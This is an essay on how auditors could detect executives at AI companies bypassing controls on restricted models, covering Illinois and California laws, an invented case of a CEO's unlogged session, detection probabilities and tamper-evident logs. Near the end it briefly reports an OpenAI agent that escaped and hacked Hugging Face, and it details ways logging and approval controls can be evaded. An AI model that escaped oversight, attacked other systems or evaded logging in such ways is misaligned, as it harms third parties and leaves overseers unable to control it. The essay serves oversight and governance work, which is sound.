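The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, has the strictest audit requirement. It covers developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, says neither California's nor New York's earlier law on advanced AI required an independent audit, but Capitol News Illinois (2026) reports that New York's required one, when a developer first became large enough to be covered. Both describe Illinois as the first state to require annual independent audits.

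The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. An auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with this part of the law. The audit report must include a detailed assessment of internal controls, including how the developer designates and empowers the senior people who implement them. The auditor therefore has to consider whether these people have enough power to apply the controls, but the law doesn't require the auditor to consider whether they have too much power over them.

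An auditor could argue that the duty exists anyway. The law requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which in the United States usually means the standards for auditing financial accounts, and those treat override as a risk in every audit. A developer could answer that those standards concern misstated accounts and that the law names no override procedure. The first reading seems reasonable to me, but an auditor who wanted to keep a client could easily adopt the second.

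The law's definitions give him few other reasons to look. The framework must cover how the developer protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". That would include an executive who copied the weights without permission. It would not clearly include one who used the model without moving the weights, or one who had the authority to grant the permission. The framework must also deal with risks from internal use, but there the law mentions evasion of oversight only by a model.

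The Illinois General Assembly also defined catastrophic risk in a way that fits misuse by leaders badly. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight", so an attack directed by a chief executive would probably fall outside the definition. Expert help with a biological weapon, however, would count no matter who asked for it. The duty to report safety incidents to the state is similarly narrow. Unauthorised access to model weights must be reported only if it results in death or injury, so a secret copy that had not hurt anyone would not qualify on that ground.

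A developer could close much of this gap voluntarily. If its framework stated that no executive may use an unreleased model without a second person's approval, the auditor would have to consider whether the company had complied. The law also offers some protection against quick changes to such a rule, because a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a chief executive suspended the approval rule on Monday and restored it on Wednesday, the company would still have to disclose the change, unless it could argue that two days without the rule were not material.

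### Who would hear about a suspected leader

Under the Illinois law, the auditor first gives its report to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Under the law's wording, the redactions also apply to officials' copies, even when they ask for access, although Cooley writes that officials receive "the audit report". The developer may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. It could plausibly cite cybersecurity to redact an account of how an executive got round an access restriction.

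This law doesn't require the auditor to report a suspicion about a leader directly to the board or the state, although a financial auditor must report fraud by senior management to the audit committee. The auditor signs the report, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and may choose a different one next year.

Lawyers may limit what an outside auditor sees, even though the law gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work. The law firm Cooley warns developers that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers confidential. This advice is ordinary, but it suggests that a company might keep its most candid account of what an executive did in privileged communications with its lawyers.

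Employees have a better way to raise concerns. The Illinois General Assembly requires large developers to let certain staff report dangers and violations anonymously, and to share those reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company need not share it with that person, but the exception doesn't forbid anyone to do so. The scheme also covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover an engineer who receives an order to open an account for the chief executive. Covered employees can go to the attorney general instead, and the company may not retaliate against them for it.

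A developer that breaks its own framework, skips the audit or makes a materially false statement about its compliance faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. For the smallest company the audit duty covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. A leader who hoped to gain a lot from secret access would be unlikely to worry about the fine, but might worry about the publicity.

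### What California added

California's governor signed two narrower laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, is a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessment of AI risks, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise, but the law expressly does not require any developer to hire one. Developers may still have a reason to hire one, because an audit that followed a standard identified under the law would be relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

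The agency's criteria could cover management override. The agency must consider existing standards from auditing and assurance bodies and, as far as practicable, align its own procedures with them, so it could ask all applicants how they would look for executives who bypass controls. The designated organisations must send the agency and the legislature a yearly summary of their standards and methods, which might show whether any of them look for override. But GovBuddy's text does not require them to tell the state what they found at a particular company.

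AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law to join a public register from 2029, and people will be able to report an auditor's misconduct to the state, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The auditor gives its report to the audited company, with a signed statement that the audit followed the law. The digest mentions no duty to look for override or report it to anyone outside the company.

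An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it. According to the final digest, auditors may not seek or accept such a job while taking part in the audit. Brundage and colleagues had recommended a cooling-off period in both directions. Without one, an auditor deciding whether to accuse a chief executive may be hoping to work for him a month later.

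## Applying override procedures to model access

The new state laws don't specify how an assessor should look for override at an AI company, so she would have to adapt the procedures the PCAOB wrote for financial accounts. The versions for model access below are all inferences from those procedures, and no standard requires them.

Suppose an AI company keeps one powerful model, without the usual safeguards, for internal research. Two named people must approve each session (one stretch of use by one person or program), and the company logs it. Twelve administrators have privileged access, which lets them change the permissions, settings or records that bind everyone else. The chief executive has no such access, but he can give the administrators orders.

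### Permission changes in place of journal entries

An executive who wanted to get round the two approvals would probably need an administrator to change at least one permission. The nearest equivalent to journal-entry testing is therefore to examine all records of privileged access and permission changes, including changes to the logging and to the approval rule itself. A company might have a few thousand of these records a year, so software could check every one and the assessor could read the unusual ones.

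Anyone reviewing access to a model first needs to know that the access records are complete. Auditors add a year's entries to the opening balance and compare the result with the closing balance, and the same arithmetic works for permissions. If 40 people could use the model on 1 July, and the records show 25 grants and 18 removals over the next year, 47 people should have access at the end. If the system lists 48, someone gained access without leaving a record.

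This check fails if an administrator grants access, removes it three days later and deletes both records, because the total is still 47. To catch that, the assessor needs copies of the access list from dates in between. A copy from one random day has a 0.8% chance of falling within those three days, and the chance that at least one of 12 such copies does is about 9%. Automatic daily copies would show the grant if the administrator could not edit them.

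Logs can also be incomplete without anyone intending it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. For eleven months, filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms it used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious exchanges.

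That was an accident, not an override, but an assessor who relied on the log of suspicious exchanges would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic could investigate because the raw transcripts survived. It had a model search all of them, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate safety tests, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that similar problems it did not know about were more likely than it had previously thought.

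When choosing which permission changes to read, the assessor can borrow from the PCAOB's list of suspicious features. She might look for changes that were made at odd hours, by people who rarely make them, or without a stated reason, and for changes that were reversed a few days later. PCAOB staff also remind auditors in a paper on journal entries that override is not limited to manual entries. Automated accounts matter even more at an AI company because, as Apollo Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, points out, AI systems may become users of other AI systems. If the log shows that a program opened a session, the assessor still has to find out who instructed the program.

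She also needs a complete list of models, because a restriction on one model may not cover versions made later. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that during the training of one Anthropic model, "helpful only" versions without safeguards existed alongside the standard one. Davidson and colleagues add that technical staff often fine-tune models (train them further), and that any fine-tuning could produce a version that breaks the original rules.

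These tests would miss a leader who uses valid access for an improper purpose. They would also miss one who asks an authorised researcher to question the model for him, because the records would show a researcher with two approvals.

### Past exceptions in place of estimates

Auditors compare last year's estimates with what happened. An assessor can do a similar check on exceptions to an AI company's model access rules. When leaders ask for an exception, they say what they want the model for and how long they need it, and the assessor can compare those statements with later use.

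| Who asked | Stated purpose | Time requested | Time used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Demonstration for a regulator | 2 days | 2 days |
| Chief executive | Productivity trial | 14 days | 95 days |
| Head of research | Safety test | 10 days | 12 days |
| Head of research | Safety test | 20 days | 21 days |

In this invented record, the head of research overran by 10% in total, which is unremarkable, since projects often run late. The productivity trial overran by 81 days. The assessor would ask who extended it, whether anyone wrote up the results, and what the chief executive did with the model after the first fortnight. He may have found the model useful and forgotten to give up his access, which would still be a weakness in the control.

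A leader can quickly invent a good reason for an exception, but may find it harder to make three months of use fit that reason. Comparing the stated purpose with actual use works only if the purpose is specific, because almost any use would fit "strategic planning". The comparison would also miss a leader who never asks for an exception, and when a leader asks for the first time, there are no earlier exceptions to check.

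### Unusual runs in place of unusual transactions

An auditor has to find out whether a large, unusual transaction had an honest business purpose. The equivalent here would be a run of the restricted model that is unusually large, happens at an odd time or belongs to no known project. The assessor would read the request, check the approvals and ask staff on the named project whether they knew about the run. She would also look for what the run should have produced, such as test results or training data. If it used 200 chips for a weekend and produced nothing, she would ask for an explanation.

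To recognise an unusual run, an assessor has to know what is normal. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists questions that would help, including how many employees can use internal models, how senior they are, what they use the models for, and what share of internal inference (the computing spent on running models) goes to models deployed internally. With these figures for each month, the assessor could see whether executives' use had suddenly grown.

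Purpose may be harder to judge in model use than in accounts. Davidson and colleagues point out that looking for weaknesses in software can be the first step in repairing or attacking it, and that some misuse becomes visible only over many sessions. They recommend reviewing patterns of use together with the user's role. Even so, a chief executive who asks a model for help with lobbying may just be doing his job. The check would also miss small runs, and large runs that produced a real result but served a second purpose too.

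### Surprise visits and confidential interviews

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels and include unannounced inspections only at the highest, but a modest version needs no new technology. The assessor picks a random day, arrives without notice and watches an administrator display the current permissions. She would miss access granted after she left, and a leader who heard she was in the building might have time to remove improper access before she saw it.

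A company can also set traps that work when no assessor is present. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to install decoys, including fake model weights, to detect unauthorised access. An assessor could ask for a decoy whose location the company's leaders do not know. It might expose someone searching for models to copy, but not a chief executive who already knew which model he wanted.

Interviews are probably the best way to learn about orders. The PCAOB suggests auditors interview staff in areas with a fraud risk. Outside reviewers of AI companies already conduct interviews of some kind. For its review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, METR interviewed key employees and received written answers and unredacted internal documents.

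The assessor should choose the interviewees herself and speak to every administrator, including those who left during the year. If she speaks to only one and then asks the chief executive about a particular incident, he can easily guess who told her. She should ask about orders that people refused as well as those they obeyed, since a refused order leaves no permission change to find.

An interview can give her a lead but rarely proof. The PCAOB warns that people who report fraud may be mistaken or have motives of their own. Silence is weak evidence that nothing is wrong when the chief executive can dismiss everyone she speaks to. An administrator may not know whether an order was improper. Anthropic's revised policy on reporting breaches of its safety rules, released internally in February 2026, may help in such cases because it lets employees make informal inquiries about possible violations.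 Interviews will become less useful if AI systems take over the administrators' work, as Davidson and colleagues fear.

Internal auditors could carry out many of these checks between the assessor's visits. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists access controls, logging and override controls among the subjects an internal audit team could cover. The team would report to the board. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that an in-house team reduces the security risk of sharing sensitive information but may be less independent than an outside one. WorldCom's internal auditors reported mostly to the chief financial officer, so the assessor should check who can set the team's budget and dismiss its head.

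### Three sessions missing from the log

The assessor learns most when she can compare the company's log with a record that the company's leaders do not control. Suppose the company rents its chips from an outside host. The host records when each job starts and ends, how many chips it uses and which stored model it loads. For the year to 30 June 2026, the company's access log lists 1,200 sessions with the restricted model, but the host's records list 1,203.

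The assessor matches the logged sessions to the host's records one by one, using start time, length and model, because comparing the totals is not enough. The totals would also differ by three if the log omitted five real sessions and included two that never ran. Each of the 1,200 logged sessions matches one in the host's records, which leaves three that the log does not contain.

| Session in the host's records | What the assessor finds | Her conclusion |
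|---|---|---|
| 11 minutes, a Tuesday in October | A chip failed and the job restarted by itself, so the host counted two sessions and the log counted one | A difference in counting |
| 40 minutes, a Thursday in January | The logging service was down for an upgrade, and the session had two approvals from the day before | A logging failure, not an override |
| 6 hours, Sunday 8 March | No request and no approvals | Unexplained |

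The March session ran under a maintenance account that several administrators share, so the host cannot identify the user. According to the permission records, one administrator exempted this account from logging on the Saturday evening and reversed the change on Monday. He gave the reason as "performance test", but nobody on the performance team remembers a test. In a confidential interview, he says that the chief executive wanted to use the model privately and told him not to file a request. The chief executive agrees that he used it, and says that he was preparing for a board meeting and thought the approval rule applied only to researchers.

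The assessor knows that a chief executive had an administrator bypass a working control, but not what he did for six hours, because nobody logged it. She therefore can't yet call it override under COSO's definition, which requires an illegitimate purpose. The secrecy counts against him, and she can ask to see what he prepared for the board. But she should tell the board's independent members about the session before she determines his purpose, as a financial auditor takes suspected fraud by executives directly to the audit committee.

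A perfect match would not have ruled out override either. The chief executive might have run a copy of the model on someone else's chips, or used an approved session for another purpose. If the host identified models only by file name, someone could have renamed one. The example also assumes better computing records than an auditor might get. Brundage and colleagues say that tracking computing use is technically difficult, and that auditors at the lower assurance levels will probably have to trust what companies report.

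### The chance of finding an override

For such a search to succeed, a trace of the override has to survive, the assessor has to select it, and she has to recognise what it means. The chance of catching an override is therefore

P(caught) = P(trace survives) × P(selected | survives) × P(recognised | selected).

Suppose these probabilities are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5. The search would then catch 27% of overrides. If the assessor began with a 5% probability that an override had occurred, and she can always clear up innocent discrepancies, a clean result lowers it to

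0.05 × 0.73 ÷ (0.05 × 0.73 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 3.7%.

This is better than the 4.9% left after a clean sample of 60 approvals, but most of the original doubt remains. The next table shows the effect of improving each part of the search.

| Change to the search | Chance of catching an override | Probability of override after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 3.7% |
| Select every surviving trace | 30% | 3.6% |
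| Raise survival from 0.6 to 0.9 | 41% | 3.0% |
| Raise recognition from 0.5 to 0.8 | 43% | 2.9% |
| Raise both survival and recognition | 65% | 1.8% |

Reading more records hardly helps, because the assessor already selects 90% of traces. If traces survive only 60% of the time, even an assessor who selected and recognised every surviving trace would miss 40% of overrides.

A company can fail to recognise evidence of misconduct even when nobody is hiding it. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Saunders writes in *AIPolitics 25* that the evidence was in OpenAI's own logs for more than a week before the company realised its agent was responsible. Misconduct by an executive who had prepared an innocent explanation would presumably be harder to recognise.

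These calculations also treat each override separately. If a leader bypassed the restriction three times, and each had an independent 27% chance of detection, the assessor would catch at least one 61% of the time. But if the same gap in the logging hid all three, her chance of catching any might stay close to 27%.

The probabilities are invented, but a company could measure something close to them. The testing team that Davidson and colleagues recommend could stage 20 harmless bypasses without warning the assessor. If she found six, she would have detected 30% of them, but with so few attempts her true detection rate could plausibly be between 12% and 54%. A leader's bypass might also be harder to find than a staged one, since he could use methods that the team did not think of.

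### What technical measures add

The two-approval rule at the invented company is a form of multi-party authorisation. Anthropic's October 2024 plans included such a rule for model weights, which would replace standing high-level access with temporary access. To get it, an employee would have to give a reason, confirm their identity with a hardware device and obtain another employee's approval. When Anthropic later activated stronger protections, it listed two-party authorisation for access to weights among more than 100 security controls.

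Those controls were mainly a defence against sophisticated non-state attackers. In May 2025 Anthropic also changed its safety policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from that security standard. A chief executive who can give orders to administrators would presumably count as such an insider. An assessor could therefore confirm that the two-party rule worked as designed without learning much about whether it would stop the chief executive.

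The number of people who can approve a request matters as well as the number of approvals required. Suppose a leader needs any two people to approve an improper request, and each person he asks has an independent 20% chance of agreeing. If only two people can approve, he succeeds 4% of the time. With five possible approvers, he succeeds 26% of the time, and with ten, 62%. A longer list is convenient when people are on holiday, but it gives him more chances to find two who will agree. More people may also refuse and know what he asked for, but this helps only if they have somewhere safe to report it.

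A tamper-evident log is one in which later changes show. A common design gives every record a fingerprint that depends on all the records before it:

fingerprintₙ = H(fingerprintₙ₋₁, recordₙ).

H is a function that turns any text into a short code, or fingerprint, and in practice any change to the text produces a different one. If someone deletes the record of a session in March, every later fingerprint stops matching. But an administrator who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the company has to send the latest fingerprint to an outsider at regular intervals. If it does so every hour, the administrator has at most an hour to rewrite a record before an outsider holds a fingerprint that would expose the change. Events that were never recorded, such as the six hours on 8 March, will still be missing from the log.

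Separate custody solves part of that problem, because someone outside the company keeps another record of the same events, as the host did with its computing records in the example. Those records would be less reliable as evidence if the assessor got them through the chief executive's office, so the contract should let the host send them directly to her. It should also require the host to tell her if the company ends the arrangement.

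| Measure | What the assessor could add to her conclusion | Who could still get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-party authorisation | One person could not open the listed routes without another's approval | Approvers who act together, or anyone who can change the rule |
| Tamper-evident log | Nobody rewrote the logged events after an outsider received the fingerprint | Whoever decides which events the system logs |
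| Separate custody of computing records | The log matches all sessions on the host's chips | The host's staff, or leaders with access to other chips |

A company gains most by combining the three. To override them, the chief executive would then need help from an approver, someone who controls the logging and someone at the host. The first two still work for him, so the person at the host may be the hardest to recruit.

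### Wording the four claims

An assessor could put much of this into the wording of her conclusion. The drafts below are illustrations, not text from any standard. They cover the four claims a company might make about its leaders. "Model R" is the invented company's restricted model.

1. For the claim that a restriction exists and operated: "In the year to 30 June 2026, the company required two named people to approve each session with Model R. This rule operated in all material respects, except on 8 March 2026, when an administrator opened a session without approval on the chief executive's instruction." One session in 1,203 is less than 0.1%, and a careless assessor might call it immaterial. It belongs in the conclusion because of who gave the order.

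2. For the claim that stated procedures found no override: "We matched all 1,203 sessions in the host's records with the access log, examined every recorded permission change and interviewed all 12 administrators. Apart from the session on 8 March, we found no sign of override. We would not have detected use of Model R on other computers, or improper use during an approved session." Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for a short audit that states how long the work took and what access the auditor had. Adding what the search could not find makes the sentence less pleasant to publish, but a reader needs to know it.

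3. For the claim that no leader can override the restriction alone: "On 30 June 2026, none of the nine executives named below could use, copy or change Model R, or alter the approval rule or its records, without the consent of someone whom that executive could not dismiss, discipline or reward. This conclusion covers the 23 routes that we identified and tested." The company cannot obtain this conclusion yet, because its chief executive needed only an administrator who answers to him. It would first have to change who employs or protects the approvers and administrators.

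4. For the claim that the leaders cannot override the restriction even together: "On 30 June 2026, the nine executives acting together could not run Model R without a key held by the outside organisation named below, and they could not end that arrangement before 30 June 2027. We assume that this organisation would not help them. We express no conclusion on models that the company trains later." If the executives could cancel with 30 days' notice, the conclusion would have to say so, and most of its value would disappear.

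The third and fourth drafts give a single date because they describe what leaders can do, which an administrator could change the next morning. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse when those conditions change. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major AI models appear roughly every 110 days, so three might arrive before the next annual report. The fourth conclusion should lapse as soon as there is a new model without the outside key.

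The assessor should also identify the version of any document she relied on. METR did this in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which takes into account changes METR expected Anthropic to make to a risk report. METR wrote a separate review of the report as it stood on 27 April 2026.

### Whether such reports are worth having

Careful wording may not be enough, because readers tend to remember a conclusion and forget its limits. A legislator who hears that an assessor "found no override" might stop asking for an outside key. On this view, attestation gives false comfort and a company would do better without it. Few people seem to argue this outright about model access, but some share the worry about false comfort. It was part of the reason the IAASB dropped its proposed statement that auditors had no fraud matters to report. Brundage and colleagues, who favour auditing,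 accept that when the stakes are very high, a very sceptical reader would not rely on even their second-highest level of assurance.

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 shows how such comfort can arise. The Next Web says the company rated one category of risk as very low while the filters on its feedback platforms were off, because it had not considered those platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its rating for that period to low. METR reviewed the section on automated research and found no problem with how Anthropic presented the evidence. METR may well have been right, but a hasty reader could have taken its review of that section as approval of the whole report.

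The objection applies most strongly to broad claims such as "our leaders cannot bypass our restrictions", and less strongly to a report that lists what the assessor matched and what she could not see. Without such a report, the reader has only the company's own statement, or no statement at all. *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* recommends assuming that a company cannot see all the ways its staff use its models unless the company specifically says otherwise. A detailed outside report gives the reader some reason to revise that assumption.

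Davidson and colleagues are more hopeful about partial safeguards. They think leaders might consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity, which safeguards could prevent from arising. A chance of detection can also deter lesser abuses. Suppose a leader gains B if nobody catches him and loses L if someone does. With a detection probability of p, override pays on average when

(1 − p) × B > p × L.

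If p is 27%, override is worthwhile when the gain is more than about 37% of the possible loss. A leader with $10 million to lose would risk it for $5 million but not for $3 million. Someone who expected to take control of a country would hardly be deterred, because the gain is enormous and he might never face the penalty. An annual audit could also come too late.

Making an executive recruit more helpers may therefore prevent more overrides than the threat of detection does. If each helper independently has a 50% chance of agreeing, the executive succeeds 50% of the time when he needs one and 12.5% when he needs three. The drop would be smaller if the helpers shared a boss and the same fears, as the WorldCom staff did.

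Others would focus on technical limits and outside power. Davidson and colleagues also hold this view, and count technically enforced terms of service among the safeguards that a leader cannot remove alone. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's 2026 safety policy advises the industry to protect its models against insiders "up to and including the CEO". But GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy now presents some demanding measures, including the Security Level 4 standard from the research organisation RAND, as recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI adds that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections.

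The controls companies are now building seem to have other purposes. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that the company had extended its monitoring to most internal use of its most advanced AI agents. The company was also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Both are useful, and the monitoring might record an executive's session, but a control against accidents may do little to stop an administrator who is following an order.

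Outside bodies also have to use the powers they have. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. The Next Web reported in August that the trust had not yet requested a review.

Technical limits and audits are more useful together than this disagreement suggests. An assessor's effort cannot make a trace survive, because that depends on who keeps the records and who can switch off the logging. But a key held outside the company does little good if the company has a second copy of the model that works without it, so someone has to look for that copy. A company with a small budget should probably first move its records out of its leaders' reach and give its administrators someone they can safely report to, then pay an assessor to match the sessions.
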